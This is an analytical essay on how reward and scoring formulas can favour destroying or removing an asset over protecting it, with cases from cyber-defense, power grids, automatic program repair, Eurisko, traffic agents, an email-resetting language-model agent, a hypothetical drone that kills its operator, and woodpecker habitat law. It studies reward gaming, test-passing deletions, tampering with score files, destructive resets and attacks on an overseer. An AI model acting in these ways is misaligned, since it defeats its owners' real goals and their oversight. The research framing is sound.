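The reward is (N − C)/N, where N is the number of machines and C is the number compromised. In a network of ten with two compromised, the reward is 0.8. If the defender could shut down those two machines, it would earn the full reward of 1, whether the program recounts the machines (8/8) or keeps N at ten while C falls to zero (10/10). In the second case, the two dead machines count as healthy. The reward would stay at 0.8 only if it were the number of clean, working machines divided by the original ten.

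By contrast, shutting down a clean machine lowers the reward from 0.8 to 7/9, or about 0.78, if the program recounts the remaining machines. This gives the defender an immediate reason to keep clean machines running, which the CAGE reward does not.

The share can also rise when the agent adds machines. Symes Thompson and colleagues left off an optional simulator feature that lets the defender create decoys, and they note that using it would make the number of machines vary during a game. If decoys counted towards N, ten clean ones would raise the reward from 0.8 (8/10) to 0.9 (18/20) without making any real machine safer. Their defender can only restore a machine or make it harder to attack, and restoring carries no penalty. On ten-machine networks their agents scored about 94 out of a possible 100, so the ability to shut machines down could have added at most about 6 points.

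A measure designed to capture continued service can have the same gap. Cadet, Boboila and colleagues (2025) measure how well a network withstands an attack in *Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense*. Their example is a payroll system with a login server, a database and a web server. For each step in which the attacker disrupts one of these, they add a loss that reflects how much the organisation depends on it. Only disruption by the attacker counts, so if a defender took the database offline to protect it, the formula would record no loss even though employees would be unable to retrieve their payslips.

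Mujtaba and colleagues point out that aggressively isolating or rebuilding machines limits an intrusion but disrupts service for legitimate users. To study what happens when operators care about something the reward omits, they left the same three kinds of server out of the reward in their experiments, then adjusted the trained agent's choices to protect them. In all these network designs, the reward formula creates an incentive to shut machines down, but none of the experiments described here recorded an agent acting on it.

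### Overloaded lines in a power grid

A power line heats up as it carries more current, and above its limit it can sag or melt. The French grid operator RTE began Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), a series of competitions in which agents try to keep the lines of a simulated grid within their limits. In some versions an agent can disconnect a line. This removes the line without destroying it, since it can be reconnected later, but it raises the same scoring question.

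*Design and implementation of an environment* (Lerousseau, 2018) describes an early version of the simulator. Its reward divides each line's current by its limit to give the line's loading, then subtracts the sum of the squared loadings. Lerousseau rejected the more obvious option, subtracting the number of overloaded lines, because of two "flaws". Two grids with the same number of overloads would get the same score even if the other lines were nearly full in one and nearly empty in the other. And for a line close to its limit, a little measurement noise could change the count.

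The correction doesn't change how disconnected lines are scored. A disconnected line carries no current, so under either formula it adds nothing to the penalty, which is the best score a line can get. Lerousseau's simulator also disconnects overloaded lines automatically, which can overload others. If customers still have power after such a cascade, the cut-load part of the reward doesn't change, however many lines are out.

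Other parts of the reward discourage disconnection. The reward subtracts a fixed penalty for each line the agent disconnects and also penalizes moving away from a reference layout of the grid. The game ends if any customer loses power. These terms keep the agent from disconnecting everything, but whether they protect a particular line depends on their size.

The competition's first official reward, preserved in the code of the simulator Grid2Op, adds up 1 − loading² over all lines, with loading capped at 1. A line at its limit scores 0 and a disconnected line scores 1, the maximum. Disconnecting a line can still lower the total, because its current moves to the lines that remain. Suppose two parallel lines share a current of 80 equally and each has a limit of 100. Each has a loading of 0.4, so the total reward is 1.68. If the agent disconnects one, the other's loading rises to 0.8 and the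 total falls to 1.36.

The result changes if one line is much stronger than the other. Let the weak line have a limit of 100 and the strong one a limit of 400. Their loadings are 0.4 and 0.1. If the agent disconnects the weak line, the strong one carries all 80 at a loading of 0.2. Here is how four rewards score the two situations:

| Reward | Both lines connected | Weak line disconnected |
|---|---|---|
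| Sum of 1 − loading² over all lines | 1.83 | 1.96 |
| Average spare capacity of connected lines | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 2 − highest loading | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Highest loading, with a penalty for disconnected lines | 1.00 | 0.61 |

When both lines are connected, either can carry the whole current if the other fails. Disconnecting the weak line removes that backup, so a single failure cuts off the supply. The first three rewards still rise because they measure the strain on the lines and not whether there is a spare.

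The average in the second row comes from another Grid2Op reward, which leaves out disconnected lines. That avoids giving them a perfect score, but the agent can still improve the average by disconnecting a heavily loaded line, just as it could by deleting the worst pump. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of L2RPN agents by van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), includes the other two formulas. The last one ignores loadings up to 0.5, so in this example the agent gains nothing by lowering the highest loading from 0.4 to 0.2. Each disconnected line also multiplies the reward by about 0.61, which accounts for the whole fall. Grid2Op also includes a reward that penalises lines still disconnected, with the largest penalty at two lines.

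In practice, the agents' controls limit the problem as much as their rewards do. Many of the agents in the survey can only rearrange connections inside substations, while fixed rules handle line switching and usually reconnect a line as soon as possible. Most agents also act only when some line nears its limit, with an average threshold of about 93%, so they would leave the two lines in the example alone.

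The tests in the survey don't show whether any of these rewards would teach an agent to disconnect lines. Van der Sar and colleagues compared six rewards on a 14-substation grid, including the one with a penalty for disconnected lines, and the agents kept the grid running for about the same time under each. But those agents could only rearrange substations. In a separate test, a fixed rule disconnected overloaded lines when a simulation showed that this would help. Trained agents used the rule only about once in a hundred games, even when a simulated opponent attacked the lines. Useful disconnections were therefore rare on that grid, but how often a fixed rule disconnects overloaded lines is weak evidence of what an agent would learn to do for reward. Lerousseau proposed a more direct trial, in which an agent would simulate disconnecting each of 186 lines at every step and choose the one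 with the highest reward. That benchmark was unfinished when Lerousseau wrote, and the agent had no option to leave every line connected.

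## Recorded cases in software and AI systems

The best-documented cases of a score that favoured deletion over care come from automatic software repair tools. These tools search through possible changes to a faulty program and keep the ones that score well. They don't learn, but their scores had the same gap as the pump penalty, and researchers have counted how often the search ended in a deletion.

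### Repair tools that delete the faulty code

GenProg, one of the best known of these tools, starts with a buggy program and a set of tests, at least one of which the program fails. It generates altered versions of the program and scores each one by the number of tests it passes. A version that passes every test counts as a repair, or patch.

Suppose an image viewer passes 19 of its 20 tests. In the twentieth, it crashes on a damaged compressed image when it should show a blank window. A programmer would add a check for damaged files. The search might instead insert an instruction that makes the decompression function return immediately, so the viewer shows a blank window for every compressed image. This version passes all 20 tests if none of the other 19 opens an undamaged compressed image.

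Here the asset is the viewer's ability to open compressed images, and the condition penalty is one point for each failed test. The missing-asset value is zero because no test requires the viewer to have this ability.

In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) checked the patches that GenProg and two similar tools, RSRepair and AE, produced for a benchmark of 105 bugs. They call a patch plausible if the patched program gives the right output on every test, and correct if it eliminates the bug. They also built a fourth tool, Kali, which can only remove functionality.

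| Tool | Bugs reported as fixed | Bugs with a plausible patch | Bugs with a correct patch | Plausible patches that only delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 | 104 of 110 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 | 37 of 44 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 | 22 of 27 |
| Kali | – | 27 | 3 | all, by design |

The last column counts patches and the others count bugs, because a tool can produce several patches for one bug.

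Most of GenProg's reported repairs did not produce the correct output on the tests. Some test scripts checked only the exit code, the number a program returns when it finishes, where zero means success. A program that immediately exits with zero would pass such a test without doing any of its work.

Of the patches that did produce the right output, 81% to 95%, depending on the tool, amounted to a single deletion. They removed a line or block of code, or inserted a return or exit statement so that the code after it never ran. Some removed features that users would want. Others removed safety checks and created new security holes, including buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory.

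Guarding the pump scores worse than scrapping it, but a correct repair of the image viewer would pass all 20 tests and tie with the deletion. In the inequality for the pump, c is the lowest penalty possible while the asset stays in place. For the viewer, c is zero if GenProg can reach a correct repair, and deletion then gains nothing over the repair. Otherwise, c is one failed test, and deletion scores strictly better because the score includes no penalty for making the change.

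GenProg probably could not have produced a correct repair for most of these bugs. Qi and colleagues compared it with SPR, a later tool whose possible changes include correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs. GenProg could have made only 3 of those 20 patches.

The score also gave the search little guidance. Most bugs came with a single failing test, so a half-finished repair scored no better than the original program. Qi and colleagues argue that under these conditions GenProg's search can easily become random. RSRepair searches at random by design, and its developers reported that it found patches faster than GenProg. Each tool tried many changes, and most of the few that passed were deletions, so neither had to discover deletion as a strategy.

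Kali works as a control in this comparison. It can only delete a line or block, force a condition to be always true or always false, or insert a return statement, yet it produced plausible and correct patches for at least as many bugs as any of the other three tools. Since a tool that only removes functionality can score this well, the score does not measure repair. The equivalent check for the pump would be to calculate, before training any agent, the return from scrapping it.

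Qi and colleagues then found or wrote a test that exposed each incorrect patch, and reran GenProg with the stronger tests on the bugs it had patched wrongly. It produced no patches. The new tests had raised the missing-asset value, so deletion was no longer rewarded, but they didn't help GenProg find a correct repair. Similarly, if a designer penalized scrapping the pump without making guarding it worthwhile, the agent would leave the pump alone.

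Deleting code is sometimes the correct fix. According to *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016), every correct patch from GenProg, RSRepair and AE was also a deletion. *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair* (2020) gives an example from the programming language PHP. Kali disabled a faulty condition in a text-comparison function, and PHP's developers had fixed the bug by removing the same condition. Like the tank of toxic solvent, such code is something its owner wants gone. The share of patches that delete something therefore overstates the failure rate somewhat. Counting the bugs whose patches were wrong gives a better figure, which for GenProg was 16 of the 18 bugs with plausible patches.

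### An empty list and a missing answer file

Two more GenProg cases appear in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who breed programs by mutation and selection. In both, as in the repair benchmark, only a search score guided GenProg.

In the first case, researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory gave GenProg a faulty sorting program. Their tests measured whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg changed the program to always return an empty list, which passed because it has no numbers out of order. This is vacuous satisfaction, since GenProg avoided the penalty for disorder by removing the numbers it applied to. A test that also required the output to contain the same numbers as the input would have caught this.

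In the second case, the score measured the difference between a program's output and the ideal output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many perfect scores suddenly appeared. One of the candidate programs had deleted all the text files when it ran. The comparison evidently treated a missing file as a perfect match, so here too someone had set the value of a missing asset without thinking about it.

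The answer files, however, were part of the scoring system, not something the researchers wanted the program to look after. By deleting them, the program tampered with the information used to compute the score. Restoring the files from a backup would have brought back the old scores. The deletion also raised the scores of many candidates at once, so the program that deleted the files gained little advantage over the others, and there was no particular reason for selection to favour deleting files again.

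*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* reports that in all of these cases the researchers eventually got improved programs by changing the score or forbidding the behaviour. This does not always work. In Qi and colleagues' rerun, correcting the score stopped the deletions but did not lead to repairs.

### Language models that write security patches

Language models now write patches too, and a model asked to fix a security hole could in principle do so by removing the vulnerable feature. *Why LLMs Fail* (2026) provides some evidence on how often this happens, although it set out to measure something else. It asked models to repair code, then scored each patch on whether a known attack still worked and how many tests of the program's ordinary behaviour still passed.

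On scales from 0 to 1, the patches averaged 0.832 for ordinary behaviour and 0.251 for security. The usual failure was a patch that left the program mostly working and the vulnerability still open. Deleting the vulnerable code would have produced nearly the opposite pattern, because the attack would fail without its target and some of the ordinary tests would fail for the same reason.

The study's percentages correspond to 319 patches. Because each security score is either 0 or 1, the average of 0.251 means that 80 patches stopped the attack. Of those, 79 also passed every test of ordinary behaviour, so at most one of the 319 patches stopped the attack in a way that broke something the tests covered.

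That is good evidence against deletions that the tests could detect. But like the GenProg scores, it can't rule out the removal of a feature that no test used, because such a patch would be among the 79 successes. The difference from GenProg may also come from how each produces a patch. GenProg generates many changes and keeps those that pass, while a model asked for a repair starts from what repairs usually look like. If developers generated many patches with a model and kept the first one that stopped the attack, or trained the model on that result, they would bring back some of the pressure that produced GenProg's deletions.

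### Eurisko's damaged ships

One of the oldest stories about a program that destroys its own assets is about Eurisko. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat used it to design fleets for Traveller, a science-fiction war game, and it won the game's American fleet tournament in 1981 and 1982. In the usual version of the story, the fleet sank its own ships as soon as they were damaged, so that they would not lower its average speed.

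Lenat's own writing supports the story less than the retellings imply. After the 1981 win, the organizers changed the rules. Lenat (1983) wrote in *Nature of Heuristics II* that the changes created more loopholes than they removed. One new loophole involved a damaged ship firing on itself and sinking "so as not to reduce the overall fleet agility". He was writing about agility, which makes a ship harder to hit in Traveller, not average speed. He also did not say that any ship had done this in a tournament match.

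Lenat's longer account of the program, *EURISKO* (1983), describes both winning fleets but does not mention the self-sinking ship. In 1981 the program entered 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, against opponents who typically had about 20. In 1982 most of its ships were fast and had no armour. For *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984), Johnson interviewed Lenat about both victories and reported several of the program's odder inventions, but not this one. Lenat's files from that period are now in a public archive and, according to *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, include material on Eurisko and Traveller, so it may be possible to check whether the design was in the 1982 fleet. Until someone does, the self-sinking ship is best treated as a loophole that Lenat described rather than something that happened.

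The design closely matches the ten-pump example. Lenat doesn't explain how the rules combined the ships' agility into one figure, but an average would produce this effect. Nine ships with an agility of 6 and a damaged one with an agility of 1 average 5.5. If the damaged ship sinks, the average rises to 6. The fleet also loses that ship's weapons, so sinking it makes sense only if the extra agility is worth more than the weapons.

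The Eurisko case differs from the pump case in what the designer wanted. Lenat wanted to win and had no separate wish to bring every ship home. If sinking a damaged ship helped him win, it served his purpose and defeated only the intentions of the people who wrote the game's rules. Many of Eurisko's better-documented tricks were of this kind. Under the 1981 rules, for example, a hit on the crew cut it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 101 fell to 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so they still had enough crew after the first such hit.

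Eurisko altered its fleets, scored them by simulating battles between them, and turned the differences between winners and losers into new design rules. Lenat supervised the search, reviewing the results about every 12 hours of computing time, discarding rules he thought invalid and rewarding those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the 1981 win and the program 40%. If a ship that sank itself survived this process, a person probably saw it and left it in.

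### The blocked on-ramp

Unlike the cases so far, those in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) involve agents trained on a reward. One agent learned something that looks like removal. It controlled cars on a ramp leading onto a simulated highway, while a standard model of human driving controlled the rest. The designers wanted the average journey to be short, but they rewarded the agent for the average speed of the traffic.

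Agents with small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly, but agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. The average speed went up because the highway traffic no longer had to make room for merging cars.

The stopped cars stayed in the reward calculation, unlike a scrapped pump. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), which uses the same simulated road, specifies that the reward averages the speed of all the cars, so a stopped car counts as zero. Blocking the ramp still raises the average because, as Pan and colleagues explain, the cars on the highway greatly outnumber those on the ramp.

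In an invented example, 20 cars are on the highway and 2 are on the ramp. If the ramp cars merge, all 22 travel at 20 metres per second. If they stop, the other 20 speed up to 24 and the average speed rises to 480/22, or about 21.8. Blocking the ramp therefore raises the reward even when the stopped cars are counted. Leaving them out would raise the average to 24 and strengthen the incentive to block the ramp.

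A better value for missing assets can't help here, because no car is missing. The problem is that the reward doesn't depend on how long a car has been waiting. A car that has stood still for an hour lowers the average speed no more than one that stopped a second ago, but its journey time keeps growing. Under the true reward in *Correlated Proxies*, the score falls without limit while the cars wait. Journey time could bring the problem back if a designer averaged it only over completed journeys, because a car that never arrives would not be counted.

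Pan and colleagues also tested a reward that does leave vehicles out, because it measured speed only near the point where the ramp joins the highway. They compare this type of flaw to a city that monitors traffic only on its highways and so pushes congestion into the side streets. Agents trained on this reward also did worse on the true objective, and their behaviour changed sharply as the networks grew. This reward is closer in form to a condition penalty that stops when the asset is no longer counted. But Pan and colleagues describe the blocked ramp only for the reward based on average speed, so the blocking is not evidence that agents exploit uncounted vehicles.

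The experiment shows how a trained agent can come to exploit a reward of this general kind without warning, although it is not a case of removal. A designer who tested only the smaller networks would have seen agents that merged properly. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect the bad policies automatically by measuring how far each policy's choices differed from those of a trusted one. Under the average-speed reward, their three main detectors ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one 53%, 55% and 71% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

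### An agent that reset its own email

The next case involves only instructions, not a search score or training. In *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave several language-model agents their own email accounts, a chat server and control of a computer. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave. The paper's first case study concerns Ash, an agent that ran on the language model Kimi K2.5.

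A researcher who was not Ash's owner asked it to keep a secret, a made-up password, and it agreed. When Ash later revealed that the secret existed, though not what it was, she asked it to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it offered partial solutions, but she kept pressing for deletion. It then looked for other methods, one of which was to reset the whole email account on its own machine, and she asked for the reset. Ash kept looking, then offered the reset again as a "nuclear" option. She approved, Ash checked once more, and it ran the reset after she approved a second time.

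Ash lost access to its mail and reported that the secret was gone. But the reset had affected only the local setup, and Ash's owner found the email still on the provider's server. He had to reinstall the mail software by hand.

Ash destroyed its owner's email set-up, but the secret it had promised to protect survived. A short summary can make it sound as if the agent destroyed what it was supposed to protect. A person pressed for the deletion, asked for the reset and approved it twice, and nobody was training a reward at any point. Kimi K2.5's developers had trained it before the study began, and that training may have shaped how readily it complied, but there is no way to tell from this case.

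Shapira and colleagues blame a lack of common sense about consequences. Ash did not consider that its owner would also lose the email, and it could have suggested changing the password instead. This diagnosis seems right, and it suggests a different remedy from the one for the pump. Ash needed to better understand its own set-up and whose permission it required, and changing a penalty formula would not have given it that understanding.

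The case is still relevant to how a designer might measure exposure. If a reward had penalized Ash for every copy of the secret it could find, the penalty would have fallen to zero after the reset because Ash could no longer see the mailbox, even though the message on the server would have been as exposed as before. This would be a problem of faulty information, like that of the cleaning robot that closes its cameras, because a correct count would restore the penalty. The readings can be identical whether an agent has blinded itself or destroyed the asset, so telling the two apart requires an independent check, such as the owner's.

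### The drone that attacked its operator

The most widely repeated example is hypothetical. In May 2023 Tucker Hamilton, a US Air Force colonel who worked on testing AI, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. Its human operator sometimes refused permission to strike, so the drone killed the operator. When its trainers took away points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders. After news outlets reported this as a real simulation, Hamilton said that he had misspoken, that the story was a thought experiment, and that the Air Force had never run such a test.

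As a thought experiment, the story is related to the pump, but the drone loses points because of the operator's refusals, not the operator's poor condition. The refusals stop once the operator is dead or can't be heard. The second half of the story is more useful to a designer because it illustrates that a penalty for one way of removing something leaves the incentive in place, so an agent that can find another way has reason to use it. But the story isn't evidence of whether a real agent would find one, because its author chose what the drone did.

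### How these cases came to light

Only the repair benchmark provides anything like a rate, with deletions making up 104 of the 110 plausible patches. This does not show how often a search ends in deletion, because GenProg found no plausible patch for most of the 105 bugs. The result also comes from older tools and limited tests, and the 2026 figures for language models suggest that it does not apply to every repair method.

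The other cases were recorded because someone was looking for failures or enjoyed the story. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* collects anecdotes from its contributors, and nobody has counted the runs in which nothing odd happened. Pan and colleagues built flawed rewards on purpose. Shapira and colleagues asked people to break their agents, and their stated aim was to show that certain failures exist, not to estimate how common they are. Retelling adds further bias, since the versions of the Eurisko and drone stories that spread were more dramatic than their sources support.

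Cases can also go unrecorded, because a successful deletion can look like good work. Several papers had studied GenProg's patches before Qi and colleagues checked systematically whether the patches were correct. In one of those earlier studies, developers maintained the patched code as accurately as code with human-written patches, and with less effort. Qi and colleagues suggest this was because most of the patches had just removed code. The deleted answer files were noticed only because so many perfect scores appeared at once. A single deletion that improved a score slightly might never have attracted attention.

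None of these records contains the complete failure, in which an agent trained on a condition penalty destroys the asset that the penalty was meant to protect. The repair tools destroyed the asset without having been trained, and the trained traffic agent removed nothing from the calculation. The absence of a complete case offers limited reassurance, because most of the agents in the pump, network and power-grid studies described earlier had no action that would permanently remove the asset, so they could not have produced one whatever their rewards encouraged.

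## Laws that led owners to destroy what was protected

Unlike most of the agents described so far, landowners in North Carolina could remove the asset they were meant to protect. Under the Endangered Species Act, the main US law on rare wildlife, an owner whose pines attracted a rare woodpecker could lose the right to cut them. Owners could avoid that risk by cutting the pines before the bird arrived. Economists have measured how much the risk affected the timber harvest.

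### A restriction that begins when the bird arrives

The US Endangered Species Act makes it illegal to "take" an endangered animal, which includes harming it. In 1975 the US Fish and Wildlife Service extended "harm" to cover habitat damage that injures the animals living there, and the Supreme Court upheld this reading in 1995. Owners could therefore break the law by felling trees on their own land, and the Act offered them no compensation for leaving the trees standing.

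The restriction applied only where a listed species lived. An owner of identical but unoccupied forest could legally clear it (Lueck and Michael, 2003, *Preemptive Habitat Destruction Under the Endangered Species Act*). A 1996 National Association of Home Builders guide for developers recommended keeping land in a state that protected species could not occupy, and called this the "scorched earth" technique.

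The red-cockaded woodpecker usually nests in pines more than 70 years old, feeds in pines as young as 30, and may travel up to 15 miles to find a new home. Guidelines from 1985 required private owners to protect 60 to 300 acres for each colony (a breeding pair with its young and a few helpers). Estimates of the lost timber income ranged from $30,000 to $200,000 per colony.

Lueck and Michael model the owner's choice over two periods. An owner who waits until the timber is fully grown earns B from it. If a woodpecker has moved in by then and the Service has found it, the owner earns only a smaller amount, A, from uses such as gathering pine needles for mulch. Let p be the chance that both things happen, and let C be the loss from cutting the trees before their best age. Cutting early pays when

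B − C > (1 − p)B + pA

which is the same as

C < p(B − A)

Like the pump inequality, this compares the cost of removing the asset with the expected charge for keeping it. If a colony would cost the owner $100,000 and p is 10%, cutting early saves the owner money on average whenever it costs less than $10,000.

Cutting pine early often cost owners little. Those who grew it only for timber earned the most by cutting it at 30 to 35 years anyway. Those who kept older trees usually also valued them for hunting or scenery, and cutting early meant losing some of that value but earning more from timber.

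*Forest Management under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael, 2004) describes the best-known case, Ben Cone's. To protect 12 colonies of red-cockaded woodpeckers, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service stopped Cone from harvesting 1,500 of his 7,200 acres, where a consultant valued the timber at $2 million. Cone then began clear-cutting potential habitat on the rest of his land, felling trees at 40 years instead of 80. In 1996 he agreed to pay about $40,000 to move the colonies to a national forest, and the Service released him from any future duties under the Act.

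### Timber harvests near woodpeckers

To test whether Cone was an exception, Lueck and Michael used Forest Service surveys of 1,199 private plots of pine or mixed pine and oak. Surveyors visited each plot in 1984–85 and again in 1989–90, and owners cleared 385 plots between the visits. Lueck and Michael counted the known woodpecker colonies within 5, 10 and 15 miles of each plot and estimated how the chance of harvest changed with the number of colonies. They allowed for the age, species and value of the trees, the productivity of the site and whether the owner was a timber company.

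These are their estimates of the chance that an owner cleared a plot between the two surveys, using colonies within 15 miles:

| Age of trees | No colonies | 7 colonies | 171 colonies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 27.8% | 28.0% | 33.8% |
| 50 years | 44.1% | 44.3% | 50.9% |
| 70 years | 61.5% | 61.7% | 67.8% |

The coastal counties with the fewest woodpeckers averaged seven colonies, and the five counties of the Sandhills region, which had the most, averaged 171. A few colonies had almost no effect on the chance of harvest, but 171 raised it by 6 or 7 percentage points.

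Owners near many woodpeckers also cut their trees younger. An increase from 7 nearby colonies to 171 lowered the average harvest age by 3.3 years in one version of the analysis and 2 years in another. Lueck and Michael doubt that every owner cut slightly early. The average would also fall by 3 years if one owner in ten cut at 40 years instead of 70.

Lueck and Michael estimate that owners in the southern coastal plain cleared between 5,090 and 15,144 extra acres of suitable pine in this way. Under ideal conditions, that land could have housed 25 to 76 colonies. The estimate for the Sandhills alone is 21 to 67 colonies, where 84 lived on private land in the early 1980s. But the Act also stopped owners from cutting forest that the birds already occupied. Lueck and Michael could not estimate how much of that forest owners would otherwise have cleared, so their figures don't show that the Act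 harmed the woodpecker overall.

Woodpeckers were not distributed across plots at random, so something other than the law could explain the pattern. The plots with the most colonies nearby are concentrated in the Sandhills. If owners there had another reason to cut early, such as a shorter drive to a sawmill, that could produce similar estimates. Lueck and Michael had no data on the distance to sawmills and assumed that transport costs were equal everywhere. Neighbouring plots also share many of the same colonies, so the sample contains fewer independent comparisons than its size suggests. The estimated effects at 10 and 15 miles were only about twice their standard errors, and the effect at 5 miles was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

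Other problems would make the effect look smaller than it was. Some plots near colonies may already have been under restrictions that barred their owners from clearing them. The Forest Service also publishes only approximate plot locations to protect owners' privacy. These can be off by up to 1.4 miles, which matters most for the 5-mile count.

### Later studies of the same bird

Zhang (2004), in *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting*, also found that owners close to woodpecker habitat were more likely to cut their timber, and more likely to clear-cut it. This held for both known habitat and habitat that owners only believed was there, which is consistent with owners acting on what they expected. Byl (2015), in *Toward More Effective Endangered Species Regulation*, estimates that owners in North Carolina were 25% more likely to harvest mature pines when woodpeckers were nearby. For 50-year-old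 trees, the figures in the table imply an increase of about 15%.

Organisations with very different views of regulation accept that the Endangered Species Act has led some owners to destroy habitat. The Environmental Defense Fund (2005), a conservation group, wrote that some owners cut trees early to avoid legal problems over woodpeckers, and that in such cases the law "made things worse". *Anti-Conservation Incentives* (2007), published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites four studies in which the Act changed owners' behaviour in ways that harmed habitat.

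The main contrary evidence comes from Lueck and Michael, who repeated the analysis of harvest age in their 2004 paper with a survey of 530 North Carolina owners covering 1993 to 1997. One estimate was that owners near many woodpeckers cut 0.72 years earlier, compared with 2 years earlier in the 1980s data. In the models that properly account for trees still standing, the effect was not statistically significant and its direction varied.

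Lueck and Michael offer two explanations. The estimates may be less reliable because the survey recorded less about the trees, and owners may have had less to fear because the Service had relaxed its enforcement by then. In 1992 the Service drafted guidelines that roughly halved the area of old pine an owner had to protect for each colony.

A third possibility is that the later survey missed the owners most likely to cut early, because it excluded timber companies. *Preemptive Habitat Destruction and the Endangered Species Act* (Michael 1998) had found that timber companies responded to the risk of woodpeckers while other private owners did not.

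### Safe harbor agreements

In 1995 the Service introduced a kind of contract called the safe harbor agreement in the Sandhills. The owner agrees to maintain the woodpecker habitat already in use, known as the baseline, and the Service promises not to add restrictions if more birds arrive. (In AI impact measures, the baseline is instead a state of the world with which the agent's effects are compared.) An owner whose land has no woodpeckers starts with a baseline of zero. According to a handbook from the Environmental Defense Fund, owners may later develop the land even if an endangered species has moved in since they signed, but the agreement doesn't lift restrictions that already applied.

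The agreement removes the penalty for any habitat above the baseline. Owners then have nothing to gain by destroying the extra habitat, but the agreement doesn't reward them for keeping it. It therefore works best for owners who already have another reason to grow old pines. The Sandhills had many such owners, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2015). They had been managing their forests in ways that also helped the woodpecker, but stopped because they feared losing income to new restrictions.

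The policy institute IATP reported that 91 Sandhills owners had enrolled 48,127 acres by the programme's tenth year. Enrolment alone is weak evidence that owners changed their behaviour, because those who already planned to keep their trees had the least to lose by signing.

*Perverse Incentives and Safe Harbors in the Endangered Species Act* (Byl, 2019) provides better evidence. Using federal records for individual parcels, Byl found that participation was associated with a drop in harvesting of 7 to 13 percentage points. That is at least as large as the increase that Lueck and Michael attributed to woodpeckers, although the samples differ. Byl matched participants with similar owners outside the programme, and separately compared changes in harvesting between groups, which removes differences that stay constant over time. Neither method fully rules out that owners signed up just when they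 had decided to stop cutting.

In earlier work, Byl had described the programme's effect as modest. In a computer-based experiment from the same work, both landowners and endangered species did better under a safe harbor programme than under strict regulation. Landowners cooperated most when financial incentives were strong, while weak incentives achieved surprisingly little.

In July 2026 the federal government removed much of the restriction that made these agreements attractive. Under its new rule, published in the Federal Register as *Rescinding the Definition of “Harm” Under the Endangered Species Act* (2026) and effective 14 September, taking an animal requires an act aimed at that animal, so altering its habitat no longer counts. Existing permits and agreements remain in force, but the agencies acknowledge that demand for some conservation work may fall. Environmental groups challenged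 the change in court, according to NPR's *Environmental groups sue government to stop a big change* (2026).

If the rule stands, private owners will have less reason either to clear land before a protected species arrives or to preserve its habitat afterwards. The pump agent likewise switches from scrapping the pump to neglecting it when the penalty is light enough.

### How landowners differ from trained agents

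The law makes removal attractive for the same reasons as the pump penalty. The owner bears a cost only if the protected species is present, can often keep it away cheaply, and receives nothing from the government for having it there. Lueck and Michael describe owners near Austin, Texas, destroying the juniper woods where the protected golden-cheeked warbler nests. A letter from the Service stating that land was unsuitable for the warbler preserve could raise the land's price by as much as 25%.

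Protecting an asset encourages its destruction only if whoever controls the asset also bears the cost of protection. Managers of public forests don't keep the income from timber, so Lueck and Michael expected them to have little reason to cut early. In the Pacific Northwest, harvests on federal land fell sharply after 1988, when courts began to restrict logging to protect the northern spotted owl, while harvests on private industrial land barely changed. But these are regional totals, and Lueck and Michael could not separate the law's effect from that of timber prices.

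Unlike an agent that learns by trial and error, landowners can respond to a rule before it has cost them anything. *Woodpecker Massacre* (Reason, 2006) reports that residents of Boiling Spring Lakes, North Carolina, felled mature pines that year after the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service told them it was looking for woodpecker habitat to map. In 1999, when state regulators proposed stricter limits on draining wetlands, North Carolina landowners drained 15 to 20 times the usual annual amount within a few months. An agent that can read its reward function, or plan with a model of it, could also act early.

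Owners have a reason to act early because the Act penalizes destruction once the animal is there, with fines of up to $50,000 and a year in prison for each violation. In 1987 a Florida development company was found guilty of killing two woodpeckers and of cutting down and burying 200 of their nesting trees, which cost it more than $1 million. An owner who cleared the trees before any woodpecker came paid nothing. If a designer penalizes an agent for destroying an asset, the agent could similarly avoid the penalty by preventing new assets from appearing.

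Enforcement is also uncertain for landowners, whereas the pump agent receives its penalty at every step. Owners have less incentive to clear habitat because they lose nothing if the Service never finds the bird. But uncertain enforcement also lets them avoid losses by killing the animals in secret, a practice Americans call "shoot, shovel, and shut up." Lueck and Michael's harvest data can't show these killings.

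Landowners care about more than the penalty. In the 1990s survey, owners who lived on their land cut their trees about 9 years later than owners who lived elsewhere. Owners who gathered pine needles for sale did not cut early near woodpeckers, and may have let their trees grow longer there. The open pine forest that the woodpecker prefers is also the easiest place to rake needles, so these owners could still earn money from their land after the bird arrived.

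## Reward shaping and the ending of episodes

A designer can add a pump's condition to the reward in a form that never makes scrapping the pump more attractive, but the proof of this also shows that the added term can't make protecting the pump more attractive. The added term can help an agent learn faster, but it doesn't change which policy is best.

### The shaping theorem

Reward shaping adds rewards to guide an agent that would otherwise wait a long time for feedback. These rewards can also teach unintended behavior. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away, and it rode in circles around its starting point.

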